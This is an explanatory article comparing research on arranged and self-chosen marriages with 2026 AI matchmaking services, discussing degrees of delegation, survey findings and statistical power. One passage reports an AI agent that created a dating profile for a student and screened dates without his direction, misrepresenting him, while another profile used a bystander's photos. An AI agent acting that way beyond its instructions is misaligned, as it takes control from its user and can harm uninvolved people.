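# Letting AI make life-defining personal choices, and what research on arranged marriage suggests

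## Ways of letting someone else choose a partner, from parents to AI

In an arranged marriage, parents or other relatives find and select the spouse, with or without the couple's approval. *Arranged Marriage* (Allendorf, 2024) reports that much of the world's population married this way around 1900. The practice remains common in South Asia. Since 2025, several companies have begun to offer AI systems that interview single people and then propose someone for them to meet. In both cases, part of a very personal decision passes to a delegate, meaning a person, firm or AI system that makes or narrows a choice on someone else's behalf.

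Marie Lansley, a divorced 36-year-old in San Francisco, tried an AI matchmaking app called Known. The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) reported that she spent about 15 minutes answering an artificial voice's questions about her upbringing, education, personality, past relationships and how serious a relationship she wanted. Weeks later she received one match, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet him.

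*The Oldest Algorithm* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes a traditional arranged match. A woman in Madurai, in southern India, knew Padmanabhan's family and another family, and thought the son of the first and the daughter of the second might get on. The families agreed, and the marriage has lasted thirty-five years.

### What makes a choice life-defining

Marriage is one of a small group of life-defining choices that people make rarely, that are hard to reverse, and that often change what people want. People also find out late how these choices turned out. A student who picks medicine at eighteen may not learn until thirty whether the work suits her, and by then the training has shaped what she cares about. Parenthood is even harder to undo, and it changes a person's priorities more than almost anything else. In end-of-life care, a relative or doctor may have to decide whether to continue treatment,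 and the patient may never be able to say what they think of the decision.

These features give reasons both for and against using a delegate. Nobody gets much practice at choosing a spouse, which favours someone who has watched many matches. But a delegate also has to wait years to see how a match turns out. And if a delegate goes by what a person wants today, the choice itself may change those wants. Families who arrange marriages partly count on this change, because they expect the couple to form their relationship after the wedding.

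Marriages are harder to reverse in some places than in others. Allendorf notes that in Muslim Southeast Asia in the early twentieth century, parents typically married their children off young, but either spouse could acceptably end the marriage later.

### Five degrees of handing over the choice

People can delegate the choice of a partner to different degrees, and the most useful question about any arrangement is what the person can still do after the delegate has acted.

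| Degree | What the delegate does | What the person can still do | Example from marriage | Example from dating technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives an opinion | Ignore it | Parents comment on a partner their son has found | An AI system coaches a user between dates |
| Filtered list | Picks out several candidates | Choose one, or none | Parents present a few suitable women | A swipe app, or an AI matchmaker that offers several introductions |
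| One proposal with a veto | Picks one candidate | Refuse, without having to find another | Parents propose a groom and ask their daughter | An AI matchmaker that offers one introduction at a time |
| Decision the person may only delay | Settles on the partner | Ask to wait | A bride may finish school first but may not turn the groom down | None of the services described below |
| Decision without consent | Settles on the partner and the date | Nothing before the event | Elders marry off a child | An AI agent that starts a search unasked (a partial case) |

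In a self-chosen marriage, often called a love marriage, the spouses chose each other, with at most advice from others. In a co-selected marriage, parents and the person marrying chose the spouse together, usually through a filtered list or a proposal with a real veto. Arranged marriages range from a proposal with a veto to a decision without consent. In a forced marriage, at least one spouse did not freely consent, so it falls in the bottom two rows.

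Mohandas Gandhi had no say in his marriage in 1883, when he was 13. In the autobiography that Allendorf quotes, he inferred that his elders had betrothed him three times, because two girls chosen for him had died. He did not remember anyone telling him about the third betrothal, and he learned of the wedding from the preparations for it. Charles Darwin, by contrast, drew up his own list of reasons for and against marrying in 1838, at 29, and proposed to Emma Wedgwood a few months later.

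Some people want their parents to choose their partner, so women who had no say in the choice cannot all be counted as forced into marriage. In a 2012 national survey in India, 88% of girls and 80% of boys aged 15 to 18 wanted an arranged marriage. They might still have wanted a veto, and a teenager's answer to a survey is weak evidence of free consent to a particular husband.

A bride and groom can be at different points on the scale. He may pick from a shortlist while she learns his name once the families have agreed on the match. Among people born in rural Java between 1953 and 1960, 56% of women said their parents had chosen their spouse without their approval, compared with 18% of men. In Nepal's Chitwan Valley, the gap persisted among couples who married between 2008 and 2012, with parents alone choosing the spouse for a third of the women and a tenth of the men.

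### How common arranged marriage is, and how it has changed

Arranged marriage was dominant in India and China around 1900, widespread in the rest of Asia, and common in parts of Africa and in the Balkans. The exception was northwest Europe, where aristocrats arranged marriages but ordinary people had chosen their own spouses since at least 1300. In 2006, 70% of American adults mistakenly thought arranged marriage had been more common in England in 1600 than in 1800. Some of the confusion comes from how people use the word "arranged". One historian whom Allendorf discusses applies it to many medieval English marriages because parents made introductions and negotiated contracts. But the bride and groom made the final decision, so on the scale above those parents were mostly advisers.

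Arranged marriage declined quickly in East Asia during the twentieth century. Parents decided 62% of Taiwanese marriages in the late 1950s and 13% by the early 1980s. In Japan, the share of women with an arranged marriage fell from 60% in the late 1950s to nearly zero in the early 2000s, according to figures collected in *The Decline of Arranged Marriage?* (Allendorf and Pandian, 2016). Nobody can give a reliable world total for today, because surveys cover spouse choice only occasionally and measure it in different ways. A Vietnamese survey offered four answers, from a match arranged by parents alone to one made without any family influence. A Chinese survey offered eight answers to how people got to know their first spouse, including "arranged marriage by parents". A woman who accepted a man her parents had found could count as arranged in the Vietnamese survey and as "introduced by relatives"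 in the Chinese one.

India has the best national data. Allendorf and Pandian used a household survey there to compare about 46,000 women's first marriages between 1970 and 2012. Interviewers asked who had chosen the husband and, if it was parents or others, whether the woman had any say.

| Who chose the husband | Married in the 1970s | Married 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents or others, and the woman had no say | about 50% | 31% |
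| Woman and parents together, or parents with her having a say | 47% | 63% |
| Woman herself | 3% | 6% |

The main change has been towards joint choice, with daughters joining their parents in the decision far more often than replacing them. But the middle row includes both women who searched alongside their parents and women who only got to express a view, and the survey cannot distinguish those who could veto a match from those who were merely consulted. The survey also left out men, who usually have more say than women, so it probably understates how much choice Indians have overall.

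National averages hide large differences between regions. In the 2000s, brides had no say in over half of marriages in North India, while in the South parents and daughters chose together in nearly 90%. In the Northeast, more than a third of women who married between 2000 and 2012 chose their husbands on their own.

People with a say in the choice often barely know their prospective spouse. Allendorf and Pandian found that 88% of women whose parents alone chose had met their husband only on the wedding day, as had 58% of women who chose jointly. Even a third of women who chose for themselves gave this answer, which raises doubts about how they understood the question, and 12% of those who reported meeting on the wedding day also said they had met him before the match was settled. Some had spoken by phone or seen a photograph, but many of these women were judging a man mostly through other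 people's descriptions.

Newer South Asian forms, with names such as "love-cum-arranged marriage", mix the two systems. Some young people choose among candidates their parents have picked. Others fall in love first and then ask their parents to organise the wedding so that it looks arranged. Still others choose freely but consider only partners they know their parents would accept, and any survey question about "who chose" would miss this filtering.

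### What AI matchmakers do in 2026

A conventional dating app shows profiles one at a time, and the user swipes right to express interest or left to decline. If two people both swipe right, they can start a conversation, as ABC7's *Dating app Bumble is ending swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* explained. The user delegates part of the choice to the software, which determines which profiles appear and in what order, but still works through a long list alone.

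Known, which opened in San Francisco in February 2026, replaces the list with an interview. Known says most members talk for about 26 minutes. *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) reported that the software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as words. It then offers a single introduction, and both people have 24 hours to accept. If either passes, the introduction closes and the search continues. If both accept and pay, the app compares their calendars and books a restaurant. Direct messages open only on the morning of the date. Beforehand, users can ask the app about the other person, and it answers from its interview with that person. A short follow-up conversation after the date informs later matches.

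The company's figures on how well this works are hard to reconcile. According to its App Store page, 80% of introductions led to dates in early testing. But co-founder Celeste Amadon said in KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world* that users had been saying yes half the time. If two people each accept half the time, independently of each other, only a quarter of introductions lead to a date. Either acceptance dropped after the test or the two figures count different things. Neither figure measures compatibility, meaning how well two particular people suit each other beyond how appealing each is to people in general. One San Diego user, Erica Solberg, told reporters that she might have swiped left on her first match, though they turned out to have a lot in common. They met only once. She talked with her second match for four hours and saw him again.

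Other services vary the same pattern. Bumble's assistant, Bee, was still in internal testing in March 2026, when The Next Web's *Bumble’s AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026) reported that it would chat privately with users about their values, goals and communication style, then suggest one match and give both people a summary of the reasons. The pair would handle the conversation and date themselves. Sitch sends several introductions with photographs, background and a reason for each, asks for feedback, and has staff review every profile. Dazed's *Would you let AI plan your next date?* reported that Amata shows users potential matches nearby and plans the date once both agree, but doesn't let them talk until two hours before they meet. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) reported that an Amata user who cancels two dates in a row temporarily loses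 access to matching. It also described Joey, which starts with a phone call, makes introductions by text, and then gives advice as the dates proceed, so it belongs in two rows of the table.

Ditto, a service for college students, leaves its users the least to do. Every Wednesday at 7 p.m., it texts them a match and a full plan for the date, which they can still decline. Its co-founder told Hod, in *Bay Area startup reinvents dating apps with AI chatbot to automate matchmaking*, that more than 160,000 students had signed up and that the service had led to more than 80,000 dates.

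The Chinese app Liangpei deliberately makes signing up slow. New users spend up to 20 minutes on a call with its "AI matchmaker", and about 60% gave up before finishing registration in the first two months, according to 陈's (2026) China Youth Daily report, *他做了款“AI红娘”，想让真诚的人“脱单”*. The app also asks five screening questions, including whether the user agrees that choosing a partner is one of life's most important decisions, and closes if the user answers no to any of them. In Israel, the entrepreneur Liad Yitzhak has built an app whose AI agents search for matches by values and preferences. It once suggested that a user meet his neighbour, according to *ה-AI מצא לו שידוך עם השכנה* (קטן, 2026).

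All these companies propose dates, which are a much smaller commitment than marriage. Someone who accepts Known's introduction commits an evening and $15 and can still decline to see the person again, while a bride who accepts the match her parents propose may have no later chance to refuse.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf with little supervision, can take over more than a matchmaker does. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, set up an agent with a tool called OpenClaw and told it to join platforms including a social network for AI agents. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reported that the agent then created a dating profile for him on a site called MoltMatch and screened potential dates, without his direction. Luo said the profile did not show who he really was. He could still have turned down any match, but he lost control over whether a search began and how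 it presented him. June Chong, a model in Malaysia, lost more control than Luo, because one of the site's most popular profiles used her photographs even though she had no agent and used no dating apps. A scale built around the person who delegates can easily leave out other people who are affected, such as Chong.

### Parents and AI as delegates

People who hand over a search save on search costs, meaning the time, effort and money it takes to find candidates and learn about them. Lansley was describing this benefit when she told Axios that AI might help her "sift through the volume". People who delegate also risk agency costs, the losses that arise when the delegate's aims differ from their own. Parents and daughters may differ in this way over caste. In Allendorf and Pandian's data, 17% of Indian women who chose their own husbands married outside their caste, compared with fewer than 5%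 of those whose parents took part in the choice.

That gap probably overstates the effect of parents' involvement. A woman who already has a partner of another caste may avoid asking her parents, which puts her in the self-chosen group. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who enters each kind of marriage rather than by the marriage itself. Selection effects make nearly every comparison between arranged and self-chosen couples harder to interpret.

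Parents and AI matchmakers both rule out most candidates before the person sees anyone, and the person rarely learns who was ruled out. Both also describe the candidate they propose, so the person's veto depends partly on information from whoever proposed the match. Parents may also care about the family's standing, and the company that runs the AI may care about its income.

Human and AI matchmakers know different things, however. Padmanabhan argues that the women who made matches in his community had watched a boy for fifteen years and could tell whether he was quiet because he was content or because he was suppressed. They had seen how a family coped when the father retired early. An AI matchmaker starts with half an hour of what people say about themselves. Padmanabhan's evidence is his own marriage and one relative's four fruitless months on a matrimonial website. That website had human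 counsellors working from the same thin profiles, so his complaint is as much about matchmakers not knowing the people involved as about AI. He also grants that migration has scattered the people who had this knowledge.

Software can consider more candidates than a person can. Amadon wants Known to feel like a friend who "knows everybody in your city instead of a couple hundred people". A company can also compare thousands of first dates, while a mother may arrange three weddings in her life.

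Parents have far more power than an app over someone who refuses a match. Amata can suspend an account, whereas some South Asian families have responded to marriages across caste or religion with ostracism, forcible separation and even murder. But parents also take on duties that no app does. In the Indian communities that Allendorf describes, a family that arranged a daughter's marriage is responsible for her well-being afterwards, and she can typically go home if her husband beats or abandons her. If she chose him herself, her relatives may think she has given up her claim to their support.

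## How arranged and self-chosen marriages turn out

Relatives who have watched a family for years might choose a better husband for a young woman than she would herself. Researchers have looked for evidence of this since the 1960s. Most have asked people in arranged and self-chosen marriages how satisfied they are or how much they love their spouse. A few have counted divorces or children instead.

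Studies conflict on whether arranged or self-chosen marriages turn out better. In *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024) grouped earlier studies by their results. Studies in China, Israel, Nepal, Turkey and India had found warmer feelings in self-chosen marriages, while others in Japan and India had found them in arranged marriages. Studies in India, Israel and Nepal had found no significant difference, so results varied even within India. The grouping is itself open to dispute, because the first group includes a 2005 study by Jane Myers and colleagues that, according to Tomasik (2014) in *Arranged-marriage satisfaction*, found no significant difference in satisfaction.

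### Satisfaction and love

Among the older studies, the best sample comes from Chengdu, China, where 586 women, representative of those over 20 who had ever married, were interviewed in 1987. The sociologists Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte reported in 1990 that wives who had chosen their husbands were more satisfied with their marriages than wives in arranged marriages. The gap appeared at every length of marriage and remained after they adjusted for other differences in the women's backgrounds.

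Whyte (2020), in *Confronting puzzles in understanding Chinese family change*, combined six of the interview answers about how each match came about into a scale of freedom of choice. The scale captures degrees of control that a yes-or-no question misses. But the women had married over a span of 55 years, and most of the strictly arranged marriages were among the older women. Any comparison of arranged and self-chosen marriages in this sample therefore partly compares women who married before Communist rule remade Chinese cities with women who married afterwards.

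Myers and her colleagues surveyed 45 people in arranged marriages in India and compared their answers with existing data on Americans who had chosen their own spouses. The Americans attached more importance to love and loyalty, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with both. Everyone in the Indian group had an arranged marriage and none of the Americans did, so the study can't separate the effect of arranging a marriage from other differences between the two countries. The Americans also scored higher on humour and self-care, and the Indians on spirituality and nutrition. The difference in nutrition, at least, is unlikely to come from how the spouses were chosen.

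A 2008 study by Jayamala Madathil and James Benshoff, which Sorokowski and colleagues count in favour of arranged marriage, also compared Indians in arranged marriages with Americans in self-chosen ones. Indians in arranged marriages who lived in the United States were more satisfied than both the Americans and people in arranged marriages in India, so something about migrating, or about the people who migrate, probably explains part of the result.

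For *Relationship outcomes in Indian-American love-based and arranged marriages* (2012), Regan, Lakhanpal and Anguiano avoided differences between countries by recruiting only Indians living in the United States, 28 in arranged marriages and 30 in self-chosen ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, commitment, passionate love or companionate love (the affection of close friends), and both gave high ratings. Regan pointed out that many people in modern arranged marriages can veto a match, and that parents and friends influence many love marriages. The two groups may therefore have chosen their spouses in fairly similar ways.

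Sorokowski and colleagues studied five societies where both kinds of marriage exist: the Bhotiya of the Indian Himalayas, the Igbo of Nigeria, the Kimeru of Kenya, the Meru of Tanzania and the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Between 2012 and 2020 they asked 598 people whether they had chosen their spouse or someone else had. They then read out 16 statements about intimacy, passion and commitment, and scored each answer from 1 to 3. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of marriage across the whole sample, but the results varied between societies. The gaps below are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, and a plus sign means people in self-chosen marriages scored higher.

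| Society | People in self-chosen marriages | People in arranged marriages | Gap in intimacy | Gap in passion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhotiya | 42 | 68 | +0.53 | +0.54 |
| Igbo | 15 | 83 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Kimeru | 107 | 17 | +0.31 | −0.27 |
| Meru | 21 | 97 | −0.66 | −0.62 |
| Tsimane' | 48 | 100 | +0.58 | +0.27 |

Several of these figures are based on very few people. The Meru result is the only clear one in favour of arranged marriage, and it depends on 21 women who had chosen their husbands. The sample included no Meru men.

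Most people also scored near the top of the scale. All 110 Bhotiya gave the highest possible answers on commitment. Their two averages for intimacy were 2.99 and 2.94 out of 3, although the gap looks sizeable in the table. When nearly everyone gives the top answer, a few lower answers can produce a large standardised gap, and the scale cannot distinguish a good marriage from a very good one.

The same high scores count against the common belief that arranged marriages begin with commitment but little intimacy or passion. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whose theory of love is the basis for the scale, had suggested that this happens in some cultures and called it "empty love". In all five societies, people in arranged marriages averaged about 2.5 or more on both intimacy and passion. They and the people in self-chosen marriages all answered aloud to a visiting researcher, which may have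 raised both groups' scores.

The largest comparison, by Xueshen Ding, was based on how people met their partners, which is slightly different from whether their marriages were arranged. Ding used answers that 12,883 people across 25 Chinese provinces and regions gave to the China Family Panel Studies between 2010 and 2020. Hedrih (2025) reported in *Marriages are happier when partners find each other without intermediaries* that people who had met their partner on their own were more satisfied than people who had met through someone else. Those introduced by relatives were less satisfied than those introduced by friends.

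Ding, however, compared how couples met, and a couple introduced by a relative can still choose each other freely. His group of people who had help combined those whose parents settled the match with those who used a dating site or a televised matchmaking show. He measured satisfaction with a single question. Hedrih also suspects that how people meet a partner mostly reflects how they generally behave in relationships. If so, the introduction itself may have little effect.

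### Does love grow in arranged marriages?

According to an old saying, love matches start hot and grow cold, while arranged marriages start cold and grow hot. The usual evidence for it is a 1982 study by Usha Gupta and Pushpa Singh in Jaipur, India. They gave 25 self-chosen and 25 arranged couples a love questionnaire with a maximum score of 91. Among the self-chosen couples, those married for less than a year averaged 70 points and those married for more than ten years averaged 40. For the arranged couples, the corresponding averages were 58 and 68.

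Gupta and Singh questioned each couple only once, so they did not see anyone's love grow or fade. They compared newlyweds with different couples who had married about a decade earlier. Couples who defied custom to marry for love around 1970 may have faced more hostility from relatives than those who did so in 1981, and that alone could make the older group less happy. The groups were also small. Dividing 25 couples into just three bands by length of marriage leaves about eight in each, so two couples scoring 20 instead of 70 would lower a group's average by more than 12 points.

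In a 2013 study, the psychologist Robert Epstein and two colleagues asked people to recall how their love had changed over their marriages. They interviewed 30 people in arranged marriages, who rated their love at the time of the wedding at 3.9 out of 10 and their present love, an average of 19 years later, at 8.5. In a second group of 22 people, who filled in an online questionnaire, the ratings rose from 5.1 to 9.2. Epstein's team accepted only people who said their love had grown, because they wanted to know what had helped it grow, so the figures can't show how often this happens, although they are often cited as proof that love grows in arranged marriages. The study also had no self-chosen couples for comparison, and 13 of the 30 interviewees belonged to the Unification Church, which is not typical of arranged marriage worldwide. The researchers guessed that love emerges in perhaps half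 of arranged marriages.

Even without that filter, memory can distort people's ratings of how much they loved their spouse at the start, and nobody can check those ratings decades later. Someone who is happy after twenty years may remember the beginning as colder than it was, because that makes a better story of how far the couple have come. Someone who is unhappy may remember it as warmer than it was.

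Measuring from the wedding also favours the saying. People who choose each other are usually already in love when they marry, so their scores have little room to rise. Many arranged couples have barely met by then. If researchers measured from the first meeting, most self-chosen couples would also show a steep rise, but before the wedding.

Other cross-sectional studies do not show the Jaipur pattern. In Chengdu, wives who had chosen their husbands were more satisfied at every length of marriage, and wives married for 20 to 24 years were the most satisfied in both kinds of marriage. Sorokowski and colleagues found the opposite of the saying among the Bhotiya, where intimacy was lower in longer arranged marriages and the advantage of self-chosen marriage appeared only after about ten years. Tsimane' couples who had been married longer reported more intimacy in both kinds of marriage. Robert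 Blood's 1967 study of Tokyo couples is the main support for the saying outside India.

These studies also compare different couples, so they cannot prove that love fades in arranged marriages, just as Gupta and Singh could not prove that it grows. To settle this, researchers would need to question the same couples repeatedly, starting before the wedding, and keep track of those who separated.

### What a study of 58 people can detect

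Johnson and Bachan (2013), in *What can we learn from studies based on small sample sizes?*, argued that 58 people are too few to support Regan and colleagues' finding of no difference. They drew a comparison with the honeymoon effect, the slight average fall in satisfaction as a marriage goes on. This effect is well established in large samples, but a study of 70 people would probably miss it.

The calculation behind the objection is short. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, conventionally 80%, of getting a significant result when a real difference exists. That chance is the study's power. For two groups, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power, in standard deviations, is approximately

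(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 28 and 30 people, the square root is 0.263 and the answer is 0.74.

A gap of 0.74 standard deviations is very large for a marriage study. It would mean that the average person in the happier group was happier than 77% of the other group. Rearranging the formula, a study would need 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.2)², or about 390, people in each group to detect a smaller gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

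| True difference, in standard deviations | Share of the other group that the average person in the happier group outscores | Chance that a study with 28 and 30 people detects it | People needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 12% | about 390 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 21% | about 175 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 48% | about 63 |
| 0.74 | 77% | 80% | about 29 |

A study of this size would miss a small difference in happiness between arranged and self-chosen marriages, in either direction, about seven times out of eight. It would miss even a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

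Most studies in this literature have small samples, so they can miss modest differences. *Trust, Romantic Love and Marital Satisfaction in Love and Arranged Marriage Couples* drew on 147 self-chosen and 114 arranged couples in Lahore, a large sample for the field. With one score per couple, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, but it could miss a smaller one. Ding's sample of 12,883 respondents has the opposite problem. If they split evenly into two groups, a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations would probably be statistically significant, though too small for any couple to notice.

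Small samples can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Cao, Chen and Katz (2024), in *Why is a small sample size not enough?*, created two artificial populations of 1,000 and repeatedly drew ten members from each. Two of their four trial studies found a significant difference between the populations and two did not, although only the members drawn had changed. Some of the disagreement between studies of arranged marriage, including those from the same country, may likewise be due to chance in who was sampled.

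### Who ends up in each kind of marriage

A larger sample does not correct for selection effects, which in Nepal can make arranged marriage seem to lead to larger families. Agey (2024), in *Arranged and non-arranged marriages have similar reproductive outcomes in Nepal*, used 2008 interviews with 1,298 women in the Chitwan Valley. Women in arranged marriages averaged 4.1 children, compared with 3.0 for those who had chosen their husbands and 2.6 for those in co-selected marriages.

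But the women in arranged marriages were about eight years older than the rest and had married roughly a decade earlier, when Nepali families were larger. They had also married younger. Once Agey adjusted for age, age at marriage, schooling and household income, the difference disappeared. She also found no difference in how many children survived to 15, across more than 4,400 births, or in how long couples took to have their first and second child.

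Agey had expected a difference because, in experiments, animals that choose their own mates often have more young, or young that survive better, than animals that are assigned mates. She suggests several reasons why people might not follow this pattern. Parents and children in Chitwan largely want the same things in a spouse, and a couple who marry with their families' blessing may get more help. Good local health care may also have kept most children alive whatever the marriage was like. She grants that her analysis may have too little statistical power to detect small differences.

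Results elsewhere are mixed. Researchers in Indonesia found fewer births and lower child survival among arranged couples, while a Chinese study found more children among couples whose parents had matched them. Births are a poor guide to how a marriage feels, but in the Nepali sample, love and the frequency of disagreements were also similar across the three kinds of marriage.

*The impact of market integration on arranged marriages in Matlab, Bangladesh* covers 1,598 marriages, more than 94% of them fully arranged. Women in love marriages were 31 on average, six years younger than women in arranged marriages, and they and their husbands had more schooling. They were also about twice as likely to have married a relative.

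In Chengdu, better-educated women had much more freedom to choose their husbands if they married before 1958, but education made no difference among women who married later. The later marriages would therefore allow a fairer comparison of arranged and self-chosen marriages, except that hardly any of the youngest wives had an arranged marriage.

Researchers can adjust for schooling and age because they can measure them. Huang, Jin and Xu (2011), economists who modelled the choice between searching alone and leaving it to parents, describe two harder-to-observe influences on that choice that bias comparisons in opposite directions. People who would struggle to find a spouse, because they have little education or face high search costs, are more likely to turn to their parents, which makes arranged marriages look worse than they are. But people are also more likely to turn to parents who are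 good at matchmaking or have a lot to gain or lose from the match. Because capable parents can also help a marriage in other ways, such as with money or a job, this makes arranged marriages look better than they are.

Nobody knows which pressure is stronger in a given place, so it is unclear which way to correct the comparison. *Love and Money by Parental Match-Making* (2011), in which the economists present Chinese survey data, shows less marital harmony among couples matched by their parents.

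Randomly assigning some people to have their parents choose their spouse would solve the problem, but no one is going to run that experiment. The next best thing would be a change in law or custom that gave some young people more choice than others of the same age and background. Chengdu may offer an example, since freedom of choice there rose sharply in the 1950s, when the state took over much of the economy and parents lost control of jobs and property. But the same upheaval changed nearly everything else about family life.

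### Divorce and the marriages that last

Divorce appears to be a firmer measure than a questionnaire, since a couple either divorced or did not. In the largest test, *Association of Divorce With Socio-Demographic Covariates in China, 1955-1985*, Zeng, Schultz and colleagues (2002) analysed the marriage histories of 13,306 women in Shanghai, Hebei and Shaanxi, 1,716 of whom had arranged marriages. They found that the risk of divorce was about 2.6 times as high in arranged marriages as in other marriages, after accounting for age at marriage, education, occupation, where the couple lived, and how many sons and daughters they had. This runs against the claim, often made by defenders of arranged marriage, that it lasts longer because both families have invested in it.

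Zeng and colleagues think this is because parents matched couples by wealth and status, and such couples lacked love to hold them together. They may be right, but divorce in China at the time depended heavily on permission. A couple usually had to tell the head of their workplace, who was likely to try to talk them out of it. They then went to the civil affairs department, which might ask relatives and friends to persuade them to stay together. If the case went to court, the persuasion could start again. One case was submitted six times without success. The divorce statistics therefore leave out many miserable marriages of both kinds.

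People in arranged marriages may also have found it easier to justify leaving. The 1950 marriage law promoted free choice of spouse, and officials called arranged marriages "feudal". The campaign to raise women's status encouraged some young people to leave such marriages. A woman could therefore present her divorce as progress only if her parents had picked her husband. Some part of the 2.6 probably reflects this, though nobody can say how much.

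Barriers to divorce differ from place to place. Nepali couples rarely divorce, so a low divorce rate there is little evidence of whether they are happy. In the Indian communities that Allendorf describes, a woman who chose her own husband may not be able to count on her family's help, so she may stay in a bad marriage that a woman with an arranged one would leave. Counting divorces would then make self-chosen marriages look more stable because they are harder to leave.

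Divorce also distorts the satisfaction studies, because couples who separate usually drop out of them. Suppose a study follows 100 arranged and 100 self-chosen couples, and in each group 80 couples score 70 for happiness and 20 score 20, for an average of 60. If half of the unhappy self-chosen couples then divorce and no arranged couple does, the average for the remaining self-chosen couples rises to 64. Self-chosen marriages now look happier, even though no couple's happiness has changed. Among the Chinese couples Zeng and colleagues studied, arranged marriages broke up more often, so the error would instead make arranged marriages look happier. The error would also grow over time as more unhappy couples left, which could make love seem to increase among those who stayed.

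### What people expect, and what the scales measure

Satisfaction with a marriage depends on what a person hoped for. Kishwar (1994), in *Love and Marriage*, cites a poll of 2,725 adults in India's five largest cities, in which 74% of women, and nearly as many men, thought arranged marriages more likely to succeed than love marriages. Most respondents departed from tradition in other ways. More than 90% said that husbands should help with the housework, and 80% would leave equal shares to a son and a daughter.

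Such beliefs could affect the comparisons in more than one way. A woman who expected a dependable partner and got one may rate her marriage highly, while another with an equally dependable husband may be disappointed because she expected romance. A woman who believes that arranged marriages succeed may also find it harder to admit that hers has not, particularly if her parents chose her husband. She may then give an interviewer the same answer, "very satisfied", as a woman who is happy with her marriage.

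Translation adds to the uncertainty. Sorokowski and colleagues had their statements translated into the local languages, but Hedrih (2026) points out in *Free-choice and arranged marriages do not differ in their love scores* that they did not report testing whether the scores mean the same thing in each culture. The Bhotiya scored highest on all three parts of love and the Tsimane' lowest. The Bhotiya may love their spouses more, or they may be more willing to agree with statements such as "I share deeply personal information about myself with my partner". Comparing people within one society reduces this problem, although husbands and wives, or older and younger people, may also understand a statement differently.

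Researchers in India often borrow scales from abroad because reliable Indian ones are scarce, according to Chauhan and Sekher (2023) in *Early marriage and marital satisfaction among young married men*. When they tried a Western satisfaction scale on young husbands in rural Uttar Pradesh, answers to its questions were highly consistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1. This suggests that the questions consistently measure one thing, but it doesn't show whether they measure the same thing in American husbands, or therefore whether the two groups' scores can be compared.

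### What the comparisons support

"No significant difference" can easily become "no difference" when others repeat a result. The university behind Regan and colleagues' study announced it under the headline *When it comes to love, arranged marriages rate the same* (2012). An earlier paper by Sorokowski's group, *Free mate choice does not influence reproductive success in humans*, mentions in passing that the two kinds of marriage do not differ in satisfaction, and cites only one source for this.

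This inference does not follow from the statistics. Even if the averages of Regan's two groups had been identical, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) would have stretched about half a standard deviation either way. A difference of that size could matter a great deal to a couple.

The pooled result from the five societies is more precise, but it also does not rule out a difference. For intimacy, the estimate was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.155 to 0.035. If Sorokowski and colleagues coded the two kinds of marriage as −1 and +1, as they did within each society, the gap between them is twice those figures. Intimacy in arranged marriages could then be from 0.3 standard deviations lower to 0.07 higher than in self-chosen ones. That range includes no difference, but most of it favors self-chosen marriage.

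To show that two kinds of marriage are equally happy, researchers would first have to set the smallest difference that matters, then show that the whole plausible range for the true difference falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, this would take about 430 people in each group, even if the true difference were zero. The small studies of love and satisfaction all had far fewer people.

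Many people in arranged marriages love their spouses and say so, in societies as far apart as those of the Himalayas and the Amazon, so a marriage arranged by parents can be a loving one. However, there is no good evidence that arranged marriages are happier overall, or that love reliably grows in them while it fades in self-chosen ones.

In large studies within a single country, self-chosen marriages tend to turn out better. But the clearest results, on satisfaction in Chengdu, divorce in three provinces and how couples met, all come from China, where the government campaigned against arranged marriage for decades. The large Nepali sample does not show this pattern.

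Most of these studies also group a woman who turned down four men before accepting her parents' fifth suggestion with a woman who first saw her husband at the wedding. If having a say matters more than who does the searching, averaging the two together would hide that.

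## What changes when people have a say in the choice

*Determinants of Marital Quality in an Arranged Marriage Society* (Allendorf and Ghimire, 2013) draws on interviews in Nepal's Chitwan Valley that asked married people whether they had any say in the match. The study found that people who took part in choosing their spouse had better marriages than people whose relatives chose alone.

### Marital quality in the Chitwan Valley

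The survey had an unusually large number of questions about marriage. Allendorf and Ghimire used factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to go together, and identified five dimensions of marital quality: satisfaction, communication, togetherness, problems and disagreements. Separating these dimensions is helpful because a couple can talk easily and still argue often.

According to Allendorf, the interviewers asked, "Who selected your spouse? Your parents/relatives, yourself, or both?" They also asked who had more influence. A woman who turned down two men and accepted a third might still answer that her parents selected him. If many women answered this way, the group counted as having no say includes women who had a veto, and the survey probably understates how much having a say matters.

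People in arranged marriages scored, on average, a third of a standard deviation lower on satisfaction than people who had chosen their own spouse. The average person who had chosen their own spouse was therefore more satisfied than about 63% of people in arranged marriages. The two groups did not differ in communication.

Allendorf and Ghimire also found that men, people with more schooling and people who had been married longer reported better marriages. Caste, occupation, age at marriage and number of children made little or no difference. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so knowing who chose the spouse does little to predict how any one marriage will turn out.

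Reported love, by contrast, was about the same however the spouse was chosen. In the 2008 Chitwan Valley survey, 45% of people whose parents chose their spouse said they loved their spouse very much, compared with 44% of those who chose alone and 43% of those who chose jointly with their parents. These percentages aren't adjusted for differences between the groups. People in arranged marriages had typically been married longer, which is associated with better marriages in Chitwan, but they also had less schooling, which is associated with worse ones.

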